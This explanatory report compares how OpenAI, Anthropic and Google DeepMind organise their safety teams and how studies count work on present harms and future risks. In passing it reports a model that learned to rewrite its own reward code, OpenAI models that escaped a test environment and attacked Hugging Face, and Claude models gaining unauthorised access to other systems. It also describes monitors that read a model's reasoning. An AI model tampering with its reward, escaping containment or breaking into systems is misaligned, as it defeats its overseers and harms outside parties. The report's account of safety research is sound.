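Silva and Oduro report that only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The gap is partly due to their coding, which did not count general references to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk. But safety papers rarely focused on the most extreme dangers either. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, while 72% were about interpretability, red teaming or alignment training. Given OpenAI's preparedness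 work, conference papers are probably a poor guide to how much the labs work on these dangers. Much of that work appears in preprints and industry reports, which Silva and Oduro leave out.

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers, including preprints from safety labs. A language model classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. A technical paper on interpretability has little reason to discuss research on discrimination, so disengagement need not mean hostility. The nearly equal totals result from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose their sources and don't show how much research each field produces.

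### How the studies would classify one paper

A 2024 Anthropic preprint shows how much the results depend on the categories. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues trained a model in situations that rewarded flattery and other simple ways of cheating. The model then sometimes rewrote the code that determined its own reward.

| Study | What it counts | Likely place for *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* |
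|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | Papers from five companies and six universities, by category and by risk area | Behavioural risks, because it concerns sycophancy; probably alignment in the main categories |
| Delaney and colleagues | Papers from three labs on large-scale risks | Power-seeking, with some overlap with model organisms |
| *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* | Blog posts and indexed papers from three labs, by title | Safety |
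| Roytburg and Miller | Conference papers, by keyword | Left out as a preprint; safety if a conference had accepted it |
| Silva and Oduro | Conference papers, by title and abstract | Left out as a preprint; safety if a conference had accepted it |

Denison and colleagues started with flattery, but they were mainly concerned that a model might progress from minor cheating to serious tampering, so by purpose their paper belongs with future risks. Strauss and colleagues nevertheless list it among their examples of research on behavioural effects, along with a Google DeepMind paper on testing for dangerous capabilities, which they include because it covers persuasion. Some of the companies' six behavioural papers may therefore be mainly about future risks, which would mean the companies have published even less on how chatbots affect users than the count suggests.

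## How has OpenAI arranged its safety teams?

Between May 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked wholly or partly on the dangers or effects of more advanced AI. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed a fourth, which OpenAI denies. Each time, OpenAI moved staff or work to other teams, so the closures are poor evidence that it gave up on future risks. However, they make it harder to tell how many people still work on those risks.

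| Team or post | Dates | Known size | What happened to it | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | About 25 at the end | Team ended; staff and some research moved | Future |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Unclear | Team ended; staff and work moved | Both |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | 7 | Team ended; staff moved | Both, if it counts as safety work |
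| Preparedness | From October 2023 | Unclear | Work divided by subject in July 2026; OpenAI denies closing the team | Future |
| Safety Systems | From 2024 or earlier | Unclear | Continues under a research executive | Both |
| Model policy | From 2025 or earlier | Unclear | Its head left at the end of 2025; work continued | Both, leaning present |
| Model behaviour | Until 2025 | About 14 | Moved into a larger research team | Present |
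| Head of ethics | August 2025 to August 2026 | 1 | The holder left | Present |

### Three teams that closed

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. OpenAI did not expect training on human feedback to work on such systems. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company gave itself four years to solve the problem and promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

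The team's plan dealt entirely with future risks. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to do much more of that research. The team would first need a way to train such a system, with AI models helping people evaluate work that people find hard to judge. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and signs of trouble in the system's internal computations. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them.

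Superalignment was partly a new name for an existing group. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who was already head of alignment. Researchers from the previous alignment team joined it, along with others from elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's work on future risks therefore grew less in 2023 than the announcement of a new team might suggest.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them, according to Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). The resignations may not have caused the breakup, since OpenAI said it had begun to integrate the team's work into its research groups "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Kahn's sources also said that Sutskever had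 not helped direct the team since late November 2023, so Leike had run it without him for more than half of its existence.

Techyes reports that Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, testified in 2026 that part of the work of Superalignment and AGI Readiness was continuing in other teams. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, describes their former jobs in more detail. Their work, most of which would have suited Superalignment, included alignment evaluations, a programme of safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe) and research on whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning.

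OpenAI's approach did change after Leike resigned, though. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman set out a view of safety that, as Kahn describes it, put much more weight on testing models in development than on theories about how to make later ones safe. This probably led safety researchers to work more closely on the next product. They wouldn't necessarily have moved from future risks to present harms, since tests of new models can address either.

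The AGI Readiness team is harder to classify. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of intellectual work. Miles Brundage led the team, which worked on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for such systems. When Brundage resigned in October 2024, OpenAI broke up the team. Fortune (2024) reported that some of its work went to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and that Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go. Under the sorting rule, studies of AI's economic effects fall under present harms and preparation for loss of control falls under future risks, so the team counts as both.

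Mission Alignment may not have been a safety team. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team to promote the company's mission of making sure AGI benefits all of humanity. Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. In early 2026 OpenAI transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". Achiam left the company about five months later.

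Superalignment was a group of machine-learning researchers with a defined technical problem, while Mission Alignment was a much smaller team with a broad brief to promote the company's purpose. It is therefore doubtful that Mission Alignment was Superalignment's successor, although several accounts describe it that way. *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, from the technology site The Next Web, calls it the successor, and Gizmodo writes that it "seems to have been". Closing Mission Alignment probably removed little alignment research, despite the team's name.

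Superalignment and Mission Alignment had about 32 people between them when they closed, equal to 16% of the roughly 200 safety staff Kolter reported for 2026. The comparison is loose because the numbers come from different years and the Superalignment figure of 25 excludes people who had already left. The total also omits AGI Readiness, whose size is unknown. Still, the closures that drew most attention probably affected a minority of OpenAI's safety staff directly.

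### The staff who deal with today's users

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it said the team's work would be "in addition to existing work" on current models such as ChatGPT and on risks including disinformation, discrimination, addiction and overreliance. OpenAI gave the work on superintelligence a team name, two leaders and a deadline, but named no team for the other problems.

This difference affects what outsiders can observe. They can date the end of the Superalignment team to within a few days. If OpenAI had moved five people off work on discrimination in the same month, there might have been no team closure for reporters to notice. A list of closures therefore tends to show losses in work on future risks but miss those in work on present harms.

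Much of the work on present harms appears to belong to Safety Systems, the guardrails and evaluations group. Lilian Weng led it until 2024, then Johannes Heidecke until July 2026. According to TNW, Heidecke worked on model alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and rule-based rewards. With rule-based rewards, a developer writes rules for a good answer, such as refusing a harmful request without lecturing the user, and trains the model partly on how well its answers follow them. The same technique can help with a user in distress and with a request for a pathogen, so Safety Systems counts as both present-harm and future-risk work. There is no public count of how many of its staff work on each.

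The model policy team focuses more on present harms. It leads research that includes how ChatGPT responds to users in mental health crises, according to WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*. It also develops the Model Spec, which covers both dangerous and everyday requests. Andrea Vallone, who led the team, left at the end of 2025 and later moved to Anthropic.

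An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company was looking for a replacement for Vallone and that her team would report to Heidecke in the meantime. Heidecke left about seven months after Vallone. If OpenAI had not filled her post by July 2026, the team had lost both its head and its temporary supervisor.

OpenAI also had a separate model behaviour team of about 14 people, who shaped ChatGPT's personality and tried to make it less sycophantic. In 2025 the company moved them into the larger group that adjusts models after their main training. It had done much the same with Superalignment's researchers a year earlier, so its habit of folding small teams into research extends to present harms as well as future risks.

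By comparison, OpenAI reportedly had only one dedicated ethicist, Chloé Bakalar, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*. Bakalar became head of ethics in August 2025 and left within a year. If the report is right, Bakalar's departure left OpenAI without dedicated ethics staff, at least until it hired someone else. Staff in model policy or Safety Systems could still work on discrimination or privacy under other titles.

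OpenAI's work on teen safety is visible mainly through its announcements. Its *Safety* news page lists a community safety report with new protections for teenagers, dated 30 October 2026, about three months after the company rearranged its safety teams. The page also lists Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads, dated ten days later. So OpenAI was still producing work for present users as well as tools for controlling AI systems. Neither item is much use for estimating staff numbers, because product engineers, policy staff and Safety Systems could all have contributed to the teen protections.

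### The July 2026 change

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and head of alignment, and made her vice president of research and safety. Heidecke told staff the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams there before, became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese, according to Zeff's Wired report *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

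Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the change in a memo that Zeff saw. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and leaving less time between releases, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety". In a statement to Wired, Chen said that safety staff should be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches.

OpenAI's safety and research teams had probably been under one executive since the spring, although most coverage described the July change as merging safety into research. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* relays a report by The Information that safety had begun to report to Chen, the research chief, and security to Brockman, within weeks of the end of Mission Alignment. Glaese also reports to Chen, according to AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss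 Who Does Not Report*. If both accounts are correct, the July change put Glaese between Chen, who already oversaw safety, and the head of Safety Systems.

An extra manager could weaken Safety Systems, because its head no longer answers directly to Chen. The change could also help, since Glaese now oversees both alignment research and the staff who test and protect products, and may be able to settle conflicts between them. TNW counts the July merger as the second of its kind in under two years. It also mentions a fellowship for outside safety researchers, which OpenAI launched in April 2026, as part of the case that safety remained a priority. The fellows may produce useful research, but they have no obvious role in launch decisions.

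The work moved, but its code under the sorting rule stayed the same because Safety Systems covered both present harms and future risks before July and still did afterwards. Whether the balance between them shifts will depend on whom Glaese hires and which problems get priority when a release is close. The announcement didn't settle either question. Heidecke's exit also reveals little about why OpenAI made the change. Gizmodo, which otherwise mocked the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders, found no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

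Sandhini Agarwal, who had also led safety teams, left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Axios also cites an August Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization". By 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim".

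### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023, a few months after its Superalignment team. Superalignment worked on AI far more capable than any that existed, while Preparedness tested each new model for catastrophic capabilities as OpenAI built it. Both teams count as working on future risks.

Preparedness had already changed leaders before the dispute. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as its head in 2025 and became what Candela described as an intern on a healthcare team. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the post, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The role still existed when Heidecke's departure became public in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

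In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after disclosing that its models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that OpenAI spread the team's work among existing teams, with different groups responsible for areas such as cybersecurity and biological risks. Brockman defended the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

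"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said on 18 August, in a statement added to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement (AI systems that help build more capable ones), all reporting to Jain. TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publication, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

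Both sides say that OpenAI has different senior staff responsible for different dangers, and neither claims that it has stopped working on them. They disagree about whether the people who do this work still form a team. TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

OpenAI's denial leaves some room for doubt because it names three subject areas and the executive above them, but no head of Preparedness. According to TNW, Scandinaro, who held that title, now has a narrower job working on the implications of self-improving AI. Preparedness might continue as a real team under Jain, or it might be a name for work that several teams now do separately. A list of its members and their managers would settle the question, as would the name of someone whose main job is to run it.

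The split may have mattered less for who makes the final decision. In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company had consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", a committee. The group outlived the July changes, as Korbak and colleagues addressed their October 2026 letter partly to it, as one of three bodies with oversight of safety. TNW therefore probably oversimplifies when it argues that Preparedness used to make the judgement that a model had become too dangerous, so that regulators, reporters and staff knew whom to hold responsible. But Preparedness staff presumably gathered much of the evidence, and the loss of a single team would make it harder for the committee to get one coherent account of a model's risks.

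At the start of August, within weeks of the new arrangement, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. TNW counts this in OpenAI's favour, as a sign that something inside the company still worked. But the slowdown is weak evidence about how well the new arrangement works, because OpenAI did not say who made the decision, and the old team could have designed or begun the tests before the end of July.

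According to the Financial Times, the team ended and its work moved, while OpenAI says the team continued with its work divided among subject leads. Neither account suggests that OpenAI moved people from future risks to present harms. Cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all count as future risks when the worry is catastrophe.

OpenAI's later account of its safety process uses different divisions again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is organised by stages in a model's life:

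- during research, OpenAI contains models in isolated test environments
- while its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely
- once customers have access, it protects against misuse and misalignment at scale

The first two stages mainly concern loss of control, and the third covers both kinds of harm. A biological risk could come up at every stage, so a subject lead would have to work with the people responsible for each.

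### Central teams or embedded staff?

Since 2024, OpenAI has mostly moved safety work from central teams with their own leadership to staff embedded in research or product teams. Google and Meta had also dispersed safety and responsibility staff by 2024. Axios reports that the companies all gave the same reason, that safety should be part of work throughout the company rather than isolated.

The main advantage of having safety researchers work with the training group is that they can act earlier. Suppose a model turns out to give useful answers about dangerous pathogens a week before launch. A central team can ask for a filter or a delay. A safety researcher who had worked with the training group from the start might have had the relevant material removed from the training data months earlier, when it was easier to do. This is essentially Chen's case for the July change, and it gets stronger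 as the time between releases shrinks, because a review at the end has less time to find problems.

Embedded staff may also know the models better. TNW points out that in a central team, the people who write the risk assessments are not those closest to the models, and warnings may be filed and forgotten. TNW adds that many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason and consider this an improvement.

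The main drawback is reduced independence. Critics cited by TNW argue that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately to top leadership. An embedded researcher may depend for promotion on a manager whose own success depends on the launch, which can discourage the researcher from raising concerns even if nobody orders them to keep quiet. Critics also told Axios in 2024 that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a role in company decisions.

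Superalignment does not fit that last claim well. It was a dedicated team led by a co-founder, and OpenAI had publicly promised it computing power, yet Kahn's sources said that the company's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Most of them thought the problem got worse after Sutskever voted to remove Altman in November 2023, although one said it had existed from the beginning. They also thought Sutskever was the only member with enough standing to win such arguments. A separate team apparently wasn't enough without a powerful advocate. Embedded researchers might have received even less, but OpenAI has no similar group to compare them with.

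Another difficulty with dividing the work by subject is that some dangers fall under more than one. The agent that attacked Hugging Face was a cybersecurity problem, since it broke into another company's systems, and a loss-of-control problem, since it left the environment in which OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI's cyber lead might reasonably study the break-in and leave the escape to alignment researchers, who would expect the cyber lead to deal with it. Noticing such gaps is presumably up to Jain, to whom all three subject leads report. But Jain is also responsible for the rest of Safety Systems, including protections for ordinary users, whereas a head of Preparedness could work on catastrophic risks full-time.

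The arrangement OpenAI describes is perhaps best seen as a mixture, in which specialists are placed close to the models but report to a safety executive. The specialists could keep some independence if Jain, and not a product manager, controls their pay and assignments, but less if Jain only coordinates people whom other managers direct. The public statements don't make clear which is the case, although this probably matters more than whether the specialists still count as a "team".

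Embedding safety staff may also affect the two kinds of harm differently. Present harms produce complaints, lawsuits and bad publicity, which reach the people who run a product even if no safety team passes them on. Because a catastrophe that hasn't happened produces none of these, staff who work on catastrophic risks rely more on someone with the authority to insist on precautions that no customer is asking for. On this view, moving the model behaviour team into a larger research team was less risky than breaking up Preparedness would be. The argument is weaker for present harms that are also easy to overlook, since a person may never find out that a model treated them unfairly because of their race.

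Embedding safety staff in other teams makes them harder to count. In May 2024, about 25 people worked on Superalignment. After OpenAI reassigned them, outsiders could not tell how much of their time each still spent on alignment. If all 25 spent half their time on it, the effort would fall to 12.5 full-time equivalents even if nobody left. It could also rise if colleagues in their new teams began to help.

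A committee, rather than a team, could provide some of the independence that critics want. Safety staff might work inside research groups while people with no stake in a launch decide whether it goes ahead. The membership of the Safety Advisory Group therefore matters. Obsolete identified the committee's chair in 2025 as Sandhini Agarwal, one of the safety leaders who left OpenAI in July 2026.

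## How do Anthropic and Google divide the work?

Most of Anthropic's safety staff work within a single company that makes one family of models, Claude. Google spreads the work across Google DeepMind, which develops its Gemini models, and other teams in a parent company with more than 180,000 employees. Neither publishes a total for its safety staff, but both describe their teams in enough detail to roughly match one company's teams with the other's.

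| The work | At Anthropic | At Google | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | Alignment; Interpretability | AGI Safety and Alignment Team | Mostly future |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Frontier Red Team; Safeguards | AGI Safety and Alignment Team, with many others | Mostly future |
| Protections in released products | Safeguards | Gemini Safety; Trust and Safety | Both |
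| Research on social effects | Societal Impacts; Economic Research | Responsible AI teams | Present |

### Anthropic's research teams

Anthropic's *Alignment* describes two main kinds of work by the company's alignment team. Some researchers develop methods and data for training Claude, including the persona it presents to users. Others test whether the models stay honest and harmless in a wide range of circumstances, and work on the safety measures around them. Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 to lead this kind of research, the same month he left OpenAI's Superalignment team.

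The testing counts as work on future risks even when it concerns past events. For example, the team assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These incidents bear on loss of control whether or not they did much damage. The persona work is more mixed, because it may affect how a far more capable Claude behaves but also shapes every conversation with today's customers.

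Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, built up its interpretability team. Anthropic calls this research a foundation for AI safety and doesn't tie it specifically to deception, so the sorting rule counts it as work on both present harms and future risks.

The Frontier Red Team, which Logan Graham led in 2025, looks for the limits of what current models can do. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the team covers cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems, and aims to produce evidence of emerging risks and build prototype defences. Most of this work concerns future risks. Some of it, such as a service that looks for security flaws in open-source software whose developers sign up, also protects people from ordinary criminals.

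Societal Impacts is the Anthropic research team that works most clearly on present harms. It studies how Claude affects people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships, partly by interviewing users. Nearly 81,000 people took part in one of its studies. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* adds that the findings lead to new tests and to changes in Claude's behaviour. Deep Ganguli built the team, which had nine members in late 2025, according to The Verge's *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. Anthropic then had more than 2,000 employees, so the team was less than 0.5% of the company.

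In March 2026 Anthropic moved the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research into a new body, the Anthropic Institute, under co-founder Jack Clark. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reported that it started with around 30 people. If Societal Impacts still had nine members, the other two teams had about 21 in total. Alignment, interpretability and Safeguards stayed outside the institute.

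The Institute works on both kinds of harm, and its own job is to tell the public what Anthropic learns about them. In its announcement Anthropic named three founding hires:

- Matt Botvinick, to lead work on AI and the rule of law
- Anton Korinek, to study how AI could change the nature of economic activity
- Zoë Hitzig, to connect the economic research to the training of models

None of the three hires joined to work on weapons or loss of control, although the Institute also planned a team to forecast AI progress. Economic research counts as work on present harms, so the hires lean that way under this classification, but Korinek in particular studies an economy with much more powerful AI.

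Anthropic has a separate Public Policy team, led by Sarah Heck, that argues for the company's positions on subjects including model safety, export controls and electricity prices. Counting this team as "governance" staff would mix safety work with ordinary lobbying.

The number of articles on each team's web page is another rough measure of how Anthropic divides its work. In November 2026 Anthropic listed 51 for alignment, 38 for the Frontier Red Team and 35 for interpretability. Economics had 26 and Societal Impacts 25, so the two teams that study effects on people accounted for 29% of the 175 articles. This count omits Safeguards, which does most of Anthropic's work on present harms but isn't listed among the research teams.

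### Safeguards covers both kinds of harm

Anthropic's Safeguards team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product design, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how they work on a model from before its training to after its release. For example, the policy staff decide what Claude should do when a user mentions self-harm, with advice from ThroughLine, which specialises in online crisis support. Safeguards passes what it learns to the staff who train Claude, so that the model can discuss the subject with care instead of simply refusing. Before release, the team tests the model on single questions and in long conversations. After release, classifiers check conversations for violations as they happen.

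The team uses much the same process for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It works out how a more capable model could help an attacker, tests how much help the model gives (partly with governments and private companies), and then checks whether the protections would block that help. An engineer who makes the classifiers faster helps prevent both self-harm and weapons development, so it wouldn't make sense to assign that engineer to only one.

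Anthropic also tests for political bias and discrimination, and Safeguards has prepared for more ordinary abuse. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, for instance, testers found that it could help people send spam. The company built new ways to detect this and added the option to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* cites the Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science for research on emerging risks, such as AI that does AI research by itself, and Safeguards for testing the company's policies with outside experts. This is a fair guide to who publishes on future risks, but it makes the division look neater than it is because it leaves out how much Safeguards does about those risks.

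Recent job advertisements support coding Anthropic's Safeguards as covering both present harms and future risks. The *Product Manager, Safeguards* post covers the risks of powerful AI as well as "ethical, technical, and social risks". The *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* coordinates research, product and safety teams when the company launches a model, and would presumably have to deal with any danger the model raised.

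Dave Orr came from Google DeepMind to take charge of Safeguards in 2025. *AGI Safety and Alignment (Google DeepMind) is hiring* lists him as one of four leaders of the team there that works on severe harms. In a discussion of *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, Orr said he moved because he was very worried about the world as AI grew more powerful. Although Safeguards leans toward present harms, its leader seems to have joined largely because of future risks.

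Anthropic has not published the size of Safeguards, but in 2025 it named the ten members of a research team that works with it, including the team's leader, Mrinank Sharma. The team was to study resistance to jailbreaks, automated red teaming, and ways to monitor models for both misuse and misalignment. *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety* (Kara, 2026) reports that Sharma resigned in February 2026. The ten are probably a small minority of Safeguards staff, since they did not run the filters, write the policies or review accounts.

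### Google's Ethical AI team

The Verge wrote that Anthropic's big competitors have no direct equivalent of the Societal Impacts team. Ganguli described its task as finding "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicise. Google used to have a team called Ethical AI with a similar task, but it lost both of its leaders after a dispute over what they could publish.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led the Ethical AI team in Google's research division. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper arguing that large language models absorb prejudice from their training text, take a lot of energy to train, and produce fluent output that readers may mistake for understanding. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for doing so and offered to agree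 on a leaving date if Google refused them.

Google ended Gebru's employment in December 2020, before any such date. The company said it had accepted a resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work, including recent efforts to reduce bias in language models. Google then fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her own correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

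The episode badly damaged Google's reputation among researchers who study present harms, but it is poor evidence that Google meant to employ fewer of them. The same month Mitchell left, Google put Ethical AI and several related teams under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. In May 2021 Croak said that Google would double its responsible AI research staff to 200 over the next few years. Google doesn't appear to have announced whether it reached that number. A larger staff could also have had less freedom to publish criticism of Google's products, and headcount doesn't measure that.

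### Two labs become one

Until 2023, Google divided work on present harms and future risks partly along the boundary between two organisations. Google Research had the large responsible AI group. DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014, had a group for technical AGI safety, although it also employed ethics researchers. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* describes two parts of that group. The Alignment team studied how an AI system might knowingly act against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment team worked on getting very capable systems to do what people want, even when people find it hard to judge whether the systems are doing so. Its targets included subtle biases and factual errors as well as deception.

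In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind. The responsible AI teams stayed in Google Research for another year, so some of the people who studied the models' effects worked in a separate organization from the people who built them.

In January 2024, WIRED reported that Google was splitting up Responsible Innovation, a group that reviewed new projects against the company's published AI principles, and moving most of its staff to Trust and Safety. In February, Google DeepMind announced an AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor. It combined existing safety teams, including those that worked on Gemini, with a new team for AGI. Its near-term aims included child safety and preventing bad medical advice, so it covered present harms as well as future risks.

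In April, chief executive Sundar Pichai moved the responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people who build the models. He moved other responsibility teams to Trust and Safety, where Google was putting more money into testing AI products. Since then, staff who work on present harms have been split between Google DeepMind and the rest of Google.

### Google DeepMind's present arrangement

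The AGI Safety and Alignment Team, led by Rohin Shah, is Google DeepMind's main group for technical work on existential risk. Farquhar and Shah write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that it focuses on "more severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of GDM". This is one of the clearest statements any lab has made about how it divides the work. The team also advises Google's executives on safety, according to Google DeepMind's 2026 job advertisement *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*.

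In 2024 the team put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on who counted as a member. That range excluded colleagues who worked on present-day safety or on resistance to attacks. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% in the first part of 2024, or about 90% in all, so it had perhaps 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. It does not seem to have published a newer figure.

A newer figure would be difficult to compare with the old one anyway. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes a team split into AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. Frontier Safety works on a framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities Google looks for in its models and what protections each requires. At first, the AGI safety team did much of this work itself. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) says the work was by then spread over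 "a huge number of teams across Google". The AGI safety team could therefore have stayed the same size while Google's effort on future risks grew a great deal.

The framework's scope has expanded toward everyday harms. Its second version added a section on misalignment, and its third added harmful manipulation. Version 3.1 introduced levels for less severe risks, with lighter requirements. Manipulation counts as a future risk when the worry is mass harm, but staff who test for it may well find problems that affect users now.

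#### Closer to the product

Shah and Farquhar report that the team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor guides to future dangers. It has since set up a group called Deep Alignment, which looks for methods that improve the alignment of current Gemini models and should also work on later ones, and helps the Gemini teams adopt them.

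Shah and Farquhar give several reasons for the change. Current models may be similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research for solutions to carry over. Choices made now, such as whether models reason in words that people can read, may be hard to reverse. And if progress is very fast, a near-future Gemini might do much of the research that produces its successors, in which case that model needs to be aligned.

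Deep Alignment still counts as work on future risks because that is its purpose, but customers might notice its results within months. Interpretability has also shifted toward work with nearer-term uses. The researchers spent much of their time on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand, but got mostly disappointing results when they tried to use them. They turned to more practical tools, including *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Google now uses probes in Gemini to detect misuse.

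Monitoring also needs help from outside the lab. A model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a difficult question. Shah and Farquhar argue that a model would need to do the same to carry out a complicated harmful plan, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of catching the plan. In their team's experiments, models struggled to get past such monitors when the task was hard enough to require written reasoning. The team then worked with Google's security staff to build monitors into the AI agents that Google uses internally. Some of those security staff work on loss of control, though few outsiders would count them as safety staff.

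Farquhar and Shah expect the team to spend a growing share of its effort putting research into practice. They also concede that the team's focus on future systems has probably made it late to useful work on present ones. Their example is research inspired by the persona selection model, Anthropic's account of why training tends to produce AI systems that behave like people. Anthropic mixed the two kinds of work more closely, and in this case it reached the work sooner because its alignment team was already training Claude's persona.

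#### The other safety teams

Google DeepMind has a separate Gemini Safety team, which *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* (2026), a job advertisement, describes as "accountable" for safety. Another advertisement, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, explains that filters and trained refusals were designed for single exchanges and are not enough for agents that act over long periods. The person hired would work with the AGI safety team to develop new training methods. Like OpenAI's work on monitoring agents, Gemini Safety's work counts as addressing both present harms and future risks.

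A third advertisement is closer to the old responsible AI work. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Multimodal Alignment, Safety and Fairness* asks for experience in modelling how AI and society affect each other, on a team that works on safety and inclusion in systems that handle images and sound as well as text. Google employs people on some of the same questions as Societal Impacts, though The Verge may be right that it has no direct equivalent of that team. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside list of the lab's safety teams, includes a mitigations group that bans accounts and trains models to refuse harmful requests, much as Safeguards does at Anthropic.

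These teams have to share a single product. Shah told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that Gemini has to satisfy perhaps 100 constraints at once, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly affect the others. A safety researcher with a promising method therefore needs the Gemini teams to test and accept it. This adds to the case for embedded staff, whether the method targets bias or deception.

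Google DeepMind also has two internal councils, which it described in April 2025. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles, and covers both present harms and future risks. It was co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, who led the lab's responsibility work. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses future risks from AGI and recommends precautions. Most council members have other jobs, so the councils show more about who makes decisions than about how many people work on safety.

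### Why the denominator matters

Google's share of safety staff can look very different depending on whether the count covers the lab or the whole company. Suppose that Google DeepMind has 5,000 employees, with 50 working on future risks and 50 on present harms, and that 400 people elsewhere in Google work on present harms from its AI products. These figures are invented, except for the 50 on future risks, which is the upper end of the 2024 estimate.

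| | Google DeepMind only | All of Google |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 100 | 500 |
| Share of all employees | 2% of 5,000 | 0.3% of 180,000 |
| Share of safety staff who work on future risks | 50% | 10% |

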